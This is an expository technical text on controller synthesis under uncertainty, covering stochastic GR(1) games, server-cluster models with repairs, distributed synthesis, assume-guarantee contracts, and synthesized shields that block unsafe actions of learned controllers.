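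A controller that succeeds almost surely in a random environment can fail in a fair one. Suppose a dispatcher picks the queues in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, whether or not the server is up. An environment could bring the server up exactly when queue 1 is next. The game then keeps returning to (up,1) and (down,2), and from both states the server sometimes comes up and sometimes goes down. The environment is therefore fair to every move, but queue 2 is never served. With a random server, the same dispatcher serves both queues almost surely. Whenever some controller wins against a random environment, there is also one that wins against every fair environment, but it may need to be a different controller.

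*Fast Symbolic Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games under Strong Transition Fairness* (2022) presents algorithms for games with fair moves. These algorithms compute sets of states, so they can use binary decision diagrams, as ordinary GR(1) tools do. Krishna and colleagues also refer to a 2023 toolchain that solves symbolic games under both fair and random uncertainty. It handles *Rabin* conditions, which are disjunctions of formulas of the form FG p ∧ GF q.

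### Chance in the controller

The controller can also use randomness. The dispatcher with a separate server for each queue must pick a queue before it sees which servers are up. Without randomness, it starved queue 1 if server 2 failed permanently.

If the controller now tosses a fair coin at every step, and the servers can't react to the current toss, queue 1 gets a turn with probability one half whenever server 1 is up. So if server 1 is up infinitely often, queue 1 almost surely gets infinitely many turns, whatever happens to server 2. The same holds for queue 2 and server 2. This controller satisfies the two separate implications that GR(1) had to combine, and it needs no memory.

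In *concurrent* games, the players move at the same time. *A survey of stochastic omega regular games* states that strategies that use randomness are more powerful in these games than those that don't. Some concurrent games can be won *limit-surely* but not with probability 1. Winning limit-surely means that for every ε greater than 0, the controller has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − ε.

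The coin doesn't help the controller if the environment can see the result before it moves. In Krishna and colleagues' coin-matching game, the controller shows its coin first, so an opponent can avoid every match however randomly the controller chooses. A server probably doesn't observe the dispatcher's coin, but an attacker who can read the dispatcher's output might.

### One chance to replace a server

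So far the controller could always try again, which is why the answers were 0 or 1. When the controller can't reverse a decision, the answer may be between 0 and 1.

Suppose the server has failed and the dispatcher must replace it once. If the replacement works, the new server is up at each step with probability p, so both guarantees hold almost surely. If the replacement fails, the server stays down forever and both guarantees fail. The probability of meeting the specification therefore equals the probability that the replacement works.

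The dispatcher can do a *hot swap*, in which jobs keep arriving, or a *drained swap*, in which it first stops accepting jobs. Draining is safer under normal load, but a burst of jobs can overwhelm the queues while the dispatcher isn't accepting any. The dispatcher detects whether there is a burst only after it has chosen the type of swap.

| | Success under normal load | Success under a burst | Success against the worst load | Success if bursts have probability q |
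|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot swap | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Drained swap | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.99 − 0.19q |

If the environment chooses the load, it responds to a drained swap with a burst. The dispatcher should therefore choose the hot swap, which gives a value of 0.9. Randomizing between the swaps wouldn't help, because any mixture does worse under a burst than the hot swap alone.

If bursts come at random, the drained swap succeeds with probability 0.99 − 0.19q, which is higher than the hot swap's 0.9 when q is below about 0.47. At q = 0.1, the drained swap succeeds with probability 0.971. A dispatcher that treats the load as an adversary would choose the hot swap, which fails more than three times as often.

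The order of moves matters here, as it does in ordinary games. If the dispatcher could see the load first, it would drain under normal load and hot-swap under a burst, with a success probability of 0.99 − 0.09q. For q = 0.3 this is 0.963, compared with 0.933 for the best choice made without seeing the load. Against an adversary, seeing the load first doesn't help, because the adversary always causes a burst and the success probability stays at 0.9.

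GF u has to stay out of the specification here too, or a failed replacement would count as a success.

Engineers rarely know q exactly. An *interval* MDP gives a range for each probability, and the controller has to allow for the worst value in the range. If q lies between 0.1 and 0.4, the drained swap succeeds with probability at least 0.914 and is the better choice. If q lies between 0.2 and 0.6, that lower bound falls to 0.876 and the hot swap is better.

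*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies interval models to drones. It tests four GR(1) specifications built from three propositions: being at the start, reaching a goal and being deadlocked. The specifications can express requirements such as repeatedly recovering and completing a task, and avoiding deadlock. The tests show that GR(1) specifications can be used on large interval models, but not that the intervals match any real drone.

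### Computing the highest probability

For an MDP, an algorithm can compute the highest probability of satisfying the specification in two stages. The first stage finds *end components*, sets of states in which the controller can stay forever while almost surely visiting every state in the set infinitely often. An end component is good if, for each guarantee, it contains a state that satisfies it, or if some assumption is false in all of its states. The second stage maximizes the probability of reaching a good component, which linear programming can do in polynomial time.

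In the swap example without GF u, the states with a working new server form a good component, and the states with a dead server form a bad one. With GF u, the dead server's component would also be good.

This method can use the GR(1) condition almost as written. The implication between the recurrence conditions is equivalent to

FG ¬p1 ∨ … ∨ FG ¬pm ∨ (GF q1 ∧ … ∧ GF qn).

This is a disjunction of *generalized Rabin pairs*, each of which can combine one FG condition with several GF conditions. *Automata with Generalized Rabin Pairs for Probabilistic Model Checking and LTL Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Gaiser and Křetínský, 2013) proposed automata with such conditions because translating LTL into ordinary Rabin automata is a crucial step in checking probabilistic systems. Keeping several GF conditions in one pair avoids adding states to track them one after another.

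Stochastic games are harder, because the environment can influence which component the play ends in. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2022) address this problem for GR(1) in *Probabilistic synthesis against GR(1) winning condition*. They argue that an ordinary two-player game leaves out chance, while an MDP doesn't separate the system from its environment, so they combine the two. Given a model, a state and a GR(1) specification, their algorithm determines how each player should choose to maximize or minimize the probability of satisfying the specification from that state. They demonstrate it on an example.

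*A learning-based synthesis approach of reward asynchronous probabilistic games* (Zhao and Liu, 2022) describes a game in which the environment and the system take turns choosing actions, and each action leads at random to one of the other player's states. In one example, a robot patrols four regions. The environment's attempt to place a hazardous item succeeds with probability 0.8, and the robot's attempt to pick one up succeeds with probability 0.5.

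If we insert a chance state after every action, the combined model becomes a stochastic game of the kind Chatterjee and colleagues had already defined in 2008, so the standard theory applies, although Zhao and colleagues call the model new and more general.

Zhao and Liu credit the GR(1) paper with defining the probability of reaching a target in these games. Let V(s) be the highest probability of reaching the target that the controller can secure from state s. It is 1 at the target and 0 where the environment can keep the play away from it. Elsewhere it satisfies

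$$V(s)=\begin{cases}\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V(s') & \text{if the controller moves at } s,\\[2pt] \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V(s') & \text{if the environment moves at } s.\end{cases}$$

P(s,a,s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. In the swap example, the environment's choice gives min(0.9, 0.9) = 0.9 after a hot swap and min(0.99, 0.8) = 0.8 after a drained one. The dispatcher's choice between the two swaps gives max(0.9, 0.8) = 0.9.

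A GR(1) specification does not define a target, because no single step completes a recurrence condition. Using the states from which the controller wins almost surely as the target works for MDPs but can fail in games.

Suppose the old server still works, and the environment decides whether and when the dispatcher must do a hot swap. The worst environment orders the swap, so the value is 0.9. The dispatcher wins almost surely only *after* a successful swap, since before that the environment might order one that fails. If we compute the probability of reaching the states where the dispatcher wins almost surely, the environment can minimize it by never ordering the swap, and the answer is 0. That answer is wrong because, without a swap, the old server keeps running and both queues get their turns, so the dispatcher wins.

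Zhao and Liu's algorithm, which maximizes expected rewards instead of probabilities, would also give this dispatcher the value 0. It uses a target set from which every play satisfies the specification, and it assigns 0 to any state from which the environment can avoid that set.

Rewards can also change which strategy is best. Suppose a successful hot swap earns 10, a successful drained swap earns 12, and a failed swap earns nothing. In the worst case, the expected rewards are 9 for the hot swap and 9.6 for the drained one. Maximizing the worst-case expected reward would select the drained swap, even though its guaranteed probability of success is only 0.8.

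### Two counters and three colours

A general method is to turn the GR(1) condition into a single implication, GF a → GF b, with two counters:

1. The counter i starts at 1 and waits for assumption pi. When pi is true, the counter moves on, returning to 1 after pm.
2. The counter j does the same for the guarantees q1, …, qn.
3. Let a be true whenever i = m and pm is true, so that the first counter completes a round. Let b be true whenever j = n and qn is true.

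The first counter completes infinitely many rounds exactly when every assumption holds infinitely often, and the second does the same for the guarantees. If the original game has N states, the new game has at most m·n·N states. The dispatcher without GF u has no assumptions, so it needs only the second counter, and its four states become eight.

A *parity condition* can then express the implication with three colours. A state gets colour 2 if b is true, colour 1 if a is true and b is false, and colour 0 otherwise. The controller wins if the highest colour that recurs for ever is even. If b recurs, the highest colour is 2 and the controller wins. If only a recurs, the highest colour is 1 and the controller loses. If neither recurs, the highest colour is 0 and the controller wins because an assumption has failed.

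This condition gives the right answer for the old server. As long as the environment leaves it running, both queues keep getting turns and colour 2 recurs, so the play counts as a win. The environment's best option is to order the swap, and the value is 0.9.

With three colours, polynomial-time algorithms can decide whether the controller wins almost surely. Computing the value is harder. Each player has an optimal strategy that uses no randomness and depends only on the current state of the enlarged game, including its counters. Such a strategy for the controller can prove that the value reaches a given threshold. Once it is fixed, only the environment has choices left, so checking the proof means solving an MDP. A strategy for the environment can prove in the same way that the value is below the threshold. Deciding whether the value reaches the threshold is therefore in both NP and co-NP,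 but nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

### Approximating the value

Solvers commonly use *value iteration*, which starts with estimates of 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else, then applies the equations for V repeatedly. The estimates rise towards the true value but may never reach it, so the program needs a stopping rule.

Zhao and Liu stop iterating when the largest change in one pass falls below a threshold θ. Suppose the dispatcher is waiting for a server that comes up with probability 0.001 at each step, and θ is 0.01. The first pass raises the estimate from 0 to 0.001. This is less than θ, so the program stops and reports 0.001, although the true probability that the server eventually comes up is 1.

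A safer program also computes an upper bound and stops when the two bounds are close. Starting the upper bound at 1 and applying the same equations is the obvious method, but the bound can stay above the true value. For example, if the dispatcher may postpone its hot swap indefinitely, the value x satisfies x = max(0.9, x). The correct solution is 0.9, but 1 also satisfies the equation, so the bound stays at 1. *Value iteration for simple stochastic games* (Eisentraut, Kelmendi and colleagues, 2022) constructs upper bounds that do converge to the value.

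*PRISM-games 3.0* extends the tool to concurrent games, in which both players choose at the same time. It uses linear programming to solve a small game at every state, and it can return randomized strategies. It relies on value iteration with classical stopping rules, so its answers may need a separate check. It stores these games state by state, which would be impractical for a GR(1) specification with a billion states.

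### A probability is not a grade

A number between 0 and 1 can also be a grade for how well a controller does something. *Quantitative Assume Guarantee Synthesis* (Almagor, Kupferman and colleagues, 2017) extends GR(1) with such grades. For example, an immediate grant that lasts two steps might get the grade 1, an immediate grant that lasts one step 2/3, and a late grant 1/3. The engineer chooses these grades, and they don't measure how often each outcome occurs.

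Suppose a dispatcher has two queues, and its grade is the fraction of them that get infinitely many turns. If it serves only queue 1, its grade is always 1/2 and queue 2 never gets a turn. If a single coin toss decides whether it serves both queues or neither, its average grade is also 1/2, but each queue has an even chance of getting infinitely many turns. The average alone can't distinguish these two dispatchers.

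When assumptions and guarantees are graded, the implication from one to the other can reasonably be defined in more than one way. If A is the grade of the assumptions and G the grade of the guarantees, the usual implication becomes max{1 − A, G}. Almagor and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this definition with a car, where A measures the fuel in the tank and G the distance driven. The car can secure a grade of 1/2 even if it drives only half the maximum distance on a full tank. Maximizing the ratio G/A instead rewards the car for using its fuel well.

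The first meaning can often reuse the ordinary GR(1) algorithm. To achieve a grade of at least T, the controller must ensure G ≥ T whenever A > 1 − T. If A and G are each the lowest grade among several recurrence conditions, this is an ordinary GR(1) specification, which requires every guarantee to reach T infinitely often if every assumption reaches a grade above 1 − T infinitely often. For other ways of combining grades, the method remains efficient if the number of assumptions and guarantees is fixed. The ratio is harder, and Almagor and colleagues solve it only approximately. Their tool handled specifications with over a million states, including some that are unrealizable in ordinary GR(1) but for which a controller can still achieve a high grade.

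They also suggest using grades to discourage vacuous wins. A play that meets the guarantees gets 1, and one that breaks the assumptions without meeting the guarantees gets 0.9. But they judge a controller by its *worst* play, which can hide the difference. The dispatcher that sends only heavy jobs always gets 0.9. The dispatcher that sends only light jobs gets 1 if the server keeps coming back, but an adversary can keep the server down, so its worst grade is also 0.9.

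If the server instead comes up at random after each light job, the dispatcher that sends only light jobs has an expected grade of 1, and the other dispatcher still has 0.9. Almagor and colleagues left synthesizing controllers that maximize the expected grade to future work, because there is no known polynomial-time solution even for simple stochastic games, in which a player only has to reach a target.

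## Can synthesis handle many components, such as a server cluster?

So far the dispatcher has had one or two servers. Suppose it now runs a cluster of 20, each of which is up, down or in repair. At each step, the controller decides which working servers get jobs and which broken ones go to the repair crew. Chance or an adversarial environment then determines which servers fail and which repairs finish.

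A model that tracks all 20 servers separately has 3²⁰ states, about 3.5 billion, without counting the queues. Each extra server triples the number, so a cluster of 100 has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ states. This growth is called *state explosion*. Binary decision diagrams can sometimes represent such large sets compactly, but synthesizing the AMBA arbiter for only 12 masters still took 21 hours.

### Counting identical servers

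If the servers are identical, the controller may only need to track how many are up, down and in repair. Twenty servers can be divided among these three conditions in 22 × 21 / 2 = 231 ways, and 100 servers in 5,151 ways.

Suppose 18 servers are up and each fails at the next step with probability 0.01, independently of the others. The probability that none fails is 0.99¹⁸, about 0.83, and the probability that exactly one fails is about 0.15. These probabilities are the same whichever 18 servers are up, so the smaller model can use them without recording which servers are up.

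The reduction is sound if swapping any two servers changes nothing that matters:

- All servers follow the same transition rules, with the same probabilities.
- The specification mentions only the counts, as in "at least 15 servers are up".
- A choice such as "repair this server" has the same effect on every server in the same condition.

Two states with the same counts are then both winning or both losing, and in a stochastic game they have the same value. Grouping states by their counts is a bisimulation here, like dividing a robot's workspace into regions. The synthesized controller orders the repair of one down server, and it doesn't matter which.

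A specification that names individual servers violates the second condition. Suppose every server must come back into service infinitely often, but another server fails each time the crew finishes a repair, and the crew always repairs the most recently failed server. Server 7 can then stay down forever even though the counts show an endless series of successful repairs.

We could track server 7 separately and count the other 19, which takes only 3 × 210 = 630 states. But the controller could then satisfy the specification by always repairing server 7 first. It's better to have the crew repair servers in the order they failed. At most 19 servers can be ahead of server 7, so the crew will reach it as long as the controller keeps ordering repairs.

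If the servers differ, the engineer can group identical ones and count within each group. Two racks of ten servers have 66 combinations of counts each, or 4,356 together. If all 20 servers are different, each is its own group and the model again has 3.5 billion states.

### Choosing an objective

Suppose a fault that the controller can't prevent takes down all the servers at once with probability 0.01 at each step. The specification "never all down" then holds for 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.37, and holds forever with probability 0.

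This makes "never all down" a poor objective for synthesis. Every controller, including one that never repairs anything, has probability 0 of meeting it, so maximizing this probability does not favor good controllers over bad ones.

The requirement that service returns infinitely often has the opposite problem. Like GF u for a server that comes up at random, it holds almost surely if the crew has a fixed chance of success at each step, however small. The table compares two crews, assuming that each has the same chance of ending an outage at every step:

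| Objective | Outages last 5 steps on average | Outages last 50 steps on average |
|---|---|---|
| No outage in the first 100 steps | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| No outage ever | 0 | 0 |
| Service returns infinitely often | 1 | 1 |
| Service returns within 10 steps of an outage | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| Long-run share of steps with service | 95% | 67% |

The crews differ only in the last two rows. GR(1) can express the ten-step limit with an added counter, but it can't express a long-run share, which requires a reward-based objective.

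### Servers that fail together

Engineers often assume that servers fail independently because this simplifies the model. Under this assumption, if each of three servers is down with probability 0.1, all three are down with probability 0.1³ = 0.001.

Now suppose the servers share a power supply that fails with probability 0.01. The probability that all three are down becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011,

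which is 11 times as high. Extra servers on the same supply hardly help. With six servers, the independent model gives one in a million, but the true probability is still about 0.01.

An engineer can't see this from the logs of individual servers. With the shared supply, each server is down 10.9 percent of the time. An engineer who assumed independence would calculate the probability that three servers are down at once as 0.109³, about 0.0013. To find the shared cause, the engineer has to check how often the servers are down at the same time.

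The mistake can also affect the controller's choices. Suppose the dispatcher runs three copies of an important job, and there are two racks with separate power supplies. If it puts all three copies in one rack, they are all down with probability 0.011. If it puts two in one rack and one in the other, the probability is

(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.0022.

The second arrangement is about five times safer, but a model with independent failures gives 0.001 for both. A model that pools the servers of both racks into one set of counts can't express the difference. The engineer has to count the servers in each rack separately and add a Boolean variable for each power supply. This gives 4 × 4,356 = 17,424 states, which is still a small model.

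### Published cluster studies

*On the Use of Model Checking Techniques for Dependability Evaluation* (Haverkort, Hermanns and Katoen, 2000) described a workstation cluster that the developers of PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, adopted as a case study. PRISM's *Workstation Cluster* has two groups of N machines. Each group has its own switch, and a backbone connects the switches. One repair unit serves the whole system.

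| Component | Average time to failure | Average repair time |
|---|---|---|
| Workstation | 500 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Switch | 4,000 hours | 4 hours |
| Backbone | 5,000 hours | 8 hours |

The model records only how many machines in each group are working. If k machines in a group are working, the group's failure rate is k times that of a single machine. For N = 512, tracking each of the 1,024 machines as up or down would take 2¹⁰²⁴ states. With counts, the model has 9,465,876 states, because each pair of counts can occur with at most 36 combined conditions of the switches, the backbone and the repair unit.

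PRISM can store this model as a decision diagram in about 1.5 megabytes, while an explicit list of its transitions takes about 650 megabytes. But calculations with the decision diagram can be slower. For N = 128, each pass of a long-run probability calculation took 32.6 seconds with decision diagrams and 0.39 seconds with the explicit list.

The cluster provides "premium" service when at least N machines are working and connected. PRISM shows that the cluster almost surely reaches premium service from every state, so premium service almost surely returns infinitely often. Other calculations give the probability that service falls below a minimum level within a given time and the expected number of repairs.

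This study analyses a cluster but does not synthesize a controller for it. When several kinds of component are broken, the repair unit picks one at random, so a switch that cuts off half the machines gets no priority over a single workstation. If a controller made this choice instead, the model would become a Markov decision process, and an algorithm could look for the best order of repairs.

Research on self-adaptive software comes closer to control. Calinescu and Kwiatkowska's *Using Quantitative Analysis to Implement Autonomic IT Systems* presents a framework that analyses a Markov chain while the system is running and adjusts the system's settings to its state, environment and objectives. In one case study, the framework manages the availability of data-centre clusters. It selects settings by analysis and doesn't synthesize a strategy from a temporal specification. In *Self-Adaptive Software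 Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime*, Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues argue that critical software should continually verify its own decisions to adapt as its environment changes. For a cluster, this could mean rechecking a repair policy when the failure rate rises.

*HaiQ* (Cámara, 2020) describes a tool that synthesizes the structure of a system, such as which clients connect to which servers, and then computes probabilities for each structure. In a small example, a server receives a request with probability 0.6. Adding a second server leaves the client's chance of success at 0.6, because each request still goes to only one server.

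*Controller Synthesis Method for Multi-Agent System Based on Temporal Logic Specification* (Huang and Cao, 2025) synthesizes controllers for probabilistic systems with several agents. Its algorithm enumerates every possible controller and checks whether it satisfies an LTL formula with the required probability. This would be impractical for our cluster even after counting reduces it to 231 states. With only two choices in each state, there are 2²³¹ controllers, more than 10⁶⁹. The method also assumes that agents outside the controller's team choose their actions with fixed probabilities, so it doesn't protect against an adversary that adapts to the controller.

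The probabilistic GR(1) algorithm of Zhao and colleagues would suit a cluster in principle, since it allows for both random failures and an adversarial load. However, the examples described earlier involve a patrolling robot and drones, so they don't test such methods on a cluster.

### Controllers that see only part of the system

So far, a single controller has observed every server. In a large cluster, each rack may have its own controller, which observes that rack's servers immediately but receives information about the others late or not at all. *Distributed synthesis* constructs several controllers that together satisfy one specification.

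For example, suppose two dispatchers share one server, and each sees only its own queue. They must never both send a job at the same step. If exactly one queue has a job, its dispatcher must send that job immediately. A central controller that sees both queues can easily meet both requirements.

Two separate dispatchers can't satisfy this specification without communicating. Suppose dispatcher A has a job at the first step. It can't tell whether the other queue is empty, and if it is, waiting breaks the rule, so A has to send the job. Dispatcher B has to send its job for the same reason, so if both have jobs, they collide. If the specification required only that each job is done *eventually*, the dispatchers could take turns on a fixed schedule without communicating.

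Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1990 that distributed synthesis from LTL is undecidable. No algorithm can determine, for every specification and every arrangement of controllers, whether suitable controllers exist. Their proof makes two controllers that can't communicate write out the steps of a computer program:

1. The environment tells each controller separately when to write the program's next configuration, meaning the full contents of its memory.
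2. If both are writing the same configuration, their outputs must match. If one is a step ahead, its output must follow correctly from the other's.
3. Neither controller knows how far the other has got, so neither can risk writing anything except the program's true computation.
4. The specification also requires the program to halt eventually.

Suitable controllers exist exactly when the program halts, and Alan Turing had shown that no algorithm can decide this for all programs.

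The undecidability result depends on some information being hidden from some controllers. Filippidis and Murray, in *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information*, note that if every controller sees everything, distributed synthesis is essentially the same as synthesizing a single controller. The problem is also decidable for some restricted specifications, and for arrangements with no *information fork*, meaning no pair of controllers that each receive information hidden from the other. Limiting the controllers' memory in advance leaves finitely many candidates to search, but a failed search doesn't rule out a solution that uses more memory.

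### Building from existing components

Engineers usually assemble software from existing parts. Lustig, Nain and Vardi (2014), in *Synthesis from Probabilistic Components*, study how to do this automatically when the parts behave randomly. The algorithm takes a library of finite-state components and may use each one any number of times.

In *control-flow* composition, only one component is active at a time. When it reaches one of its exits, a fixed plan determines which component runs next. For example, a restart routine might reach the exit "working" with probability 0.7 and "still down" otherwise. If the plan links "still down" to another restart, the server almost surely comes back. In *dataflow* composition, components run side by side and the output of one is the input of another, as when a monitor sends its readings to a dispatcher.

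Yoad Lustig and Moshe Vardi had already shown that dataflow synthesis is undecidable even without probabilities, and that control-flow synthesis is decidable. Lustig and colleagues proved that control-flow synthesis remains decidable with random components if the specification must hold with probability 1. Chatterjee, Doyen and Vardi (2015), in *The Complexity of Synthesis from Probabilistic Components*, then determined how difficult it is, and what happens when a lower probability is enough:

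| Specification for control-flow synthesis | Must hold with probability 1 | Must hold with at least a given probability below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Colours on the components' own states | decidable, in NP and co-NP | decidable, in NP and co-NP |
| A separate parity automaton | decidable, EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |

The separate automaton is harder because the plan can depend only on which exits the components used. Suppose the restart routine sometimes erases a cache, and the specification requires a reload after a restart if and only if the cache was erased. The automaton's state then depends on whether the cache was erased, but the routine leaves through the exit "working" in both cases. The plan therefore has to select the next component without information about whether a reload is required. When the colours are on the components' own states, no such information is missing, because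 each component always begins in the same start state.

In practice, the engineer could give the routine two exits, one for each case. The plan would then have the information it needs.

### Contracts between components

Another way to divide the work is to give each component a *contract*, which lists its assumptions about the other components and its guarantees to them. The engineer can then synthesize a controller for each component separately.

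*Assume-Guarantee Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games* (Wiltsche, 2015) does this for systems with both chance and an adversary. One contract in the thesis requires a room to stay at 20 °C or more, provided the windows are closed at least 30 percent of the time. For our cluster, the power system might guarantee power in 99 percent of steps. The servers' controller might guarantee service in 95 percent of steps, assuming the power system meets its guarantee. If both controllers meet their contracts, the cluster provides service in 95 percent of steps.

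This scales better because the algorithm analyses several small games instead of one large one. However, it searches only for strategies built from a separate strategy for each component, so it may miss a solution that needs closer coordination. Wiltsche tested the method on urban driving, a drone with a human operator, an aircraft's power system and room heating. Unlike the PRISM cluster study, these case studies involve controller synthesis, but none involves a server cluster.

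GR(1) contracts can fail if their liveness assumptions are circular. Suppose the dispatcher's contract guarantees that it will leave a server idle for maintenance infinitely often, assuming servers keep coming back from repair. The repair controller's contract guarantees that it will keep bringing servers back, assuming the dispatcher keeps leaving one idle. Both controllers can satisfy their contracts vacuously by doing nothing forever, because each one's assumption is then false.

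Filippidis and Murray construct contracts that avoid this. As in Moarref's example of two vehicles at an intersection, their algorithm adds the assumptions one component needs and requires another component to guarantee them. The second component must be able to keep these guarantees unconditionally. Filippidis and Murray prove that in some games, ordinary GR(1) contracts can't make the components' goals realizable from every state where cooperation could succeed. For these cases they introduce nested games, in which assumptions can be conditional. The algorithm finds suitable contracts whenever they exist, but it represents them as binary decision diagrams, which are hard to read.

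Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, start from existing contracts and calculate new ones in readable GR(1) form. Two of their operations would be useful for a cluster:

- *Composition* calculates the contract of a combined system. If the repair controller ensures GF u whenever spare parts keep arriving, and the dispatcher serves both queues whenever GF u holds, the combined system serves both queues whenever spare parts keep arriving. The internal variable u disappears.
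- *Quotient* calculates the contract of a missing component. Given the dispatcher's contract and the one we want for the whole system, it calculates what the repair controller must do.

They tested these operations on an emergency braking system. Its supervisor commands a speed based on the distance d to an obstacle, and the vehicle follows the command to within 0.5 metres per second. The target requires the vehicle's speed to be at most d − 1, so the quotient limits the commanded speed to d − 1.5.

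Composing the contracts uncovered a mismatch. Between 15 and 20 metres from an obstacle, the supervisor may command a speed below 2 metres per second, but the vehicle's contract assumes that every command to keep moving is at least 2 metres per second. The combined contract therefore assumes that the obstacle is never between 15 and 20 metres away, which rules out an ordinary approach to a stationary obstacle. Under the contract's speed limits, a vehicle 20 metres away covers at most 4.5 metres in the next second, so it can't skip the excluded range. The numbers are illustrative, but the problem doesn't appear in either component's contract.

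The calculated contracts are safe to use but may be stricter or weaker than necessary, because eliminating a variable can produce a formula outside GR(1). For example, suppose GF p → GF(p ∧ s) must hold whatever p does. If s is false infinitely often, p could be true at exactly those steps, and the implication would fail. The exact condition on s is therefore FG s, which doesn't fit the form of these contracts. In tests on small random problems, Narter and colleagues found no unsound results. Among the nontrivial problems, the calculation that strengthens conditions was exact in 35 percent of cases, and the one that weakens them was exact in 79 percent.

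Synthesis time depends mainly on how many variables the components share. In one set of tests, eliminating two Boolean variables took 0.06 seconds, six took 27 seconds, and eight took more than ten minutes. With numerical variables and linear arithmetic, even eight took less than 0.8 seconds. These tests used artificial formulas, but they suggest that the racks of a cluster should exchange a few counts instead of the status of every server.

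## Can a synthesized shield keep a learned controller safe?

The controllers so far have all come from synthesis algorithms, but many robots and software agents use a *learned controller*, one produced by training. It may be a neural network that has learned by trial and error, or an agent driven by a language model. Training doesn't prove that the controller obeys a specification. A *shield* is a synthesized component that monitors the learned controller and blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a violation, so that only the shield needs a proof.

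An algorithm constructs a shield by solving a safety game, in which the system must keep a condition true at every step. The shield then allows only actions that keep the game in the winning region.

### Braking in time

Suppose a robot has position x and a speed v of 0, 1 or 2. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1 and then moves v places. Its position must not exceed 4.

At x=2 and v=1, the learned controller selects acceleration. This would take the robot to x=4 with v=2, which breaks no rule. But even full braking would then only reduce the speed to 1, and the robot would reach x=5, which does break a rule. The shield therefore has to block the acceleration, one step before the robot would break any rule.

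The algorithm starts with the 15 states from x=0 to x=4 and discards any state from which every action leads out of the set. The first pass discards only (4,2), meaning x=4 and v=2. The second pass discards nothing, because the robot can brake in time from every other state. The winning region therefore has 14 states, and the shield allows these actions near the end of the track:

| State (x,v) | Accelerate | Keep speed | Brake |
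|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1) | blocked, leads to (4,2) | allowed | allowed |
| (2,2) | already at top speed | blocked, leads to (4,2) | allowed |
| (3,2) | already at top speed | blocked, leads to x=5 | allowed |
| (4,1) | blocked, leads to x=6 | blocked, leads to x=5 | allowed |

The calculation doesn't involve the learned controller, so the same shield works for any controller.

### From circuits to reinforcement learning

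*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed shields for hardware designs that are too complex to verify or that come from another company. A shield only has to enforce a few critical properties, so it doesn't need a complete specification.

One of their examples is the traffic lights at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The two lights must never be green at once, both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for at least one step before green passes from one road to the other. If the farm road has green and a faulty design turns both lights green, the shield can correct this by leaving only the farm road green or by turning both lights red. Either could be the output the design should have produced, so the shield tracks both possibilities until a later output rules one out.

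The shield should also change the design's output as little as possible. After a violation, a *k-stabilizing* shield may deviate from the design for at most k steps in a row. If the design commits another violation during this period, the shield still enforces the properties but no longer keeps its output close to the design's. For the traffic light, the tool found a shield with k=1 in a fraction of a second.

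Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied the idea to *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards it receives. Trying actions can be dangerous, so the shield has to work during training as well. It can do this in two ways:

- A *preemptive* shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from.
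- A *post-posed* shield lets the learner choose freely and replaces the action only if it is unsafe.

A post-posed shield also works with a controller that has finished training. During training, however, the engineer has to decide what reward to give an action that the shield has replaced. If the action gets a penalty, the learner will tend to avoid it but may still propose it sometimes. If it gets the reward earned by its replacement, the learner has no reason to avoid it. Suppose the robot proposes to accelerate at (2,1), the shield makes it keep its speed, and the learner credits acceleration with the resulting reward. Without the shield, the robot might then accelerate off the end of the track. With either choice, the shield has to stay on after training.

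The shield needs an abstraction of the environment, but this can be coarse as long as it covers everything the environment might do. Alshiekh and colleagues' example is a 100-litre hot-water tank with a valve that lets in 1 to 2 litres per second when open. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds could add 6 litres and the level must stay below 100. The learner has to discover how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. The shield doesn't need this information, and the safety game has only 602 states.

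Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the abstraction. The shield therefore interferes as little as possible for that abstraction, but if the abstraction is coarse, the shield can still block actions that are safe in reality.

### Allowing a small risk

Suppose the robot's brakes fail 1 percent of the time, leaving its speed unchanged. An ordinary shield has to allow for the brakes failing every time, so it never lets the robot start moving.

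Nils Jansen and colleagues used probabilities instead in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018). A probabilistic shield blocks actions that are too risky. At (2,1), if the robot brakes as hard as it can after its next action, the risks are:

| Next action | Brake failures needed for a violation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | none | 1 |
| Keep speed | 2 | 0.01² = 0.0001 |
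| Brake | 3 | 0.01³ = 0.000001 |

With a limit of 0.001, a shield would allow the last two. Jansen and colleagues tested their method on Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player, and calculated risks over the next ten steps. Limiting the lookahead is useful in endless tasks, where even a tiny risk per step can make an eventual violation almost certain. But a ten-step calculation can miss that an action leads to an unavoidable violation at the eleventh step.

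The probabilities may also be uncertain. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require an LTL formula to hold with at least a given probability, even for the worst transition probabilities in a known range. If the robot's brakes fail between 1 and 5 percent of the time, the worst-case risk of keeping its speed at (2,1) is 0.05² = 0.0025. This exceeds the limit of 0.001, so the robot has to brake. The researchers prove that their shield permits exactly the policies that are safe in this sense. They can also estimate the ranges from samples, but the guarantee then holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

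Software has lagged behind this theory. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a shortage of ready-made tools for adding shields to ordinary reinforcement learning. It presents TempestPy, which lets programmers build and use shields from Python.

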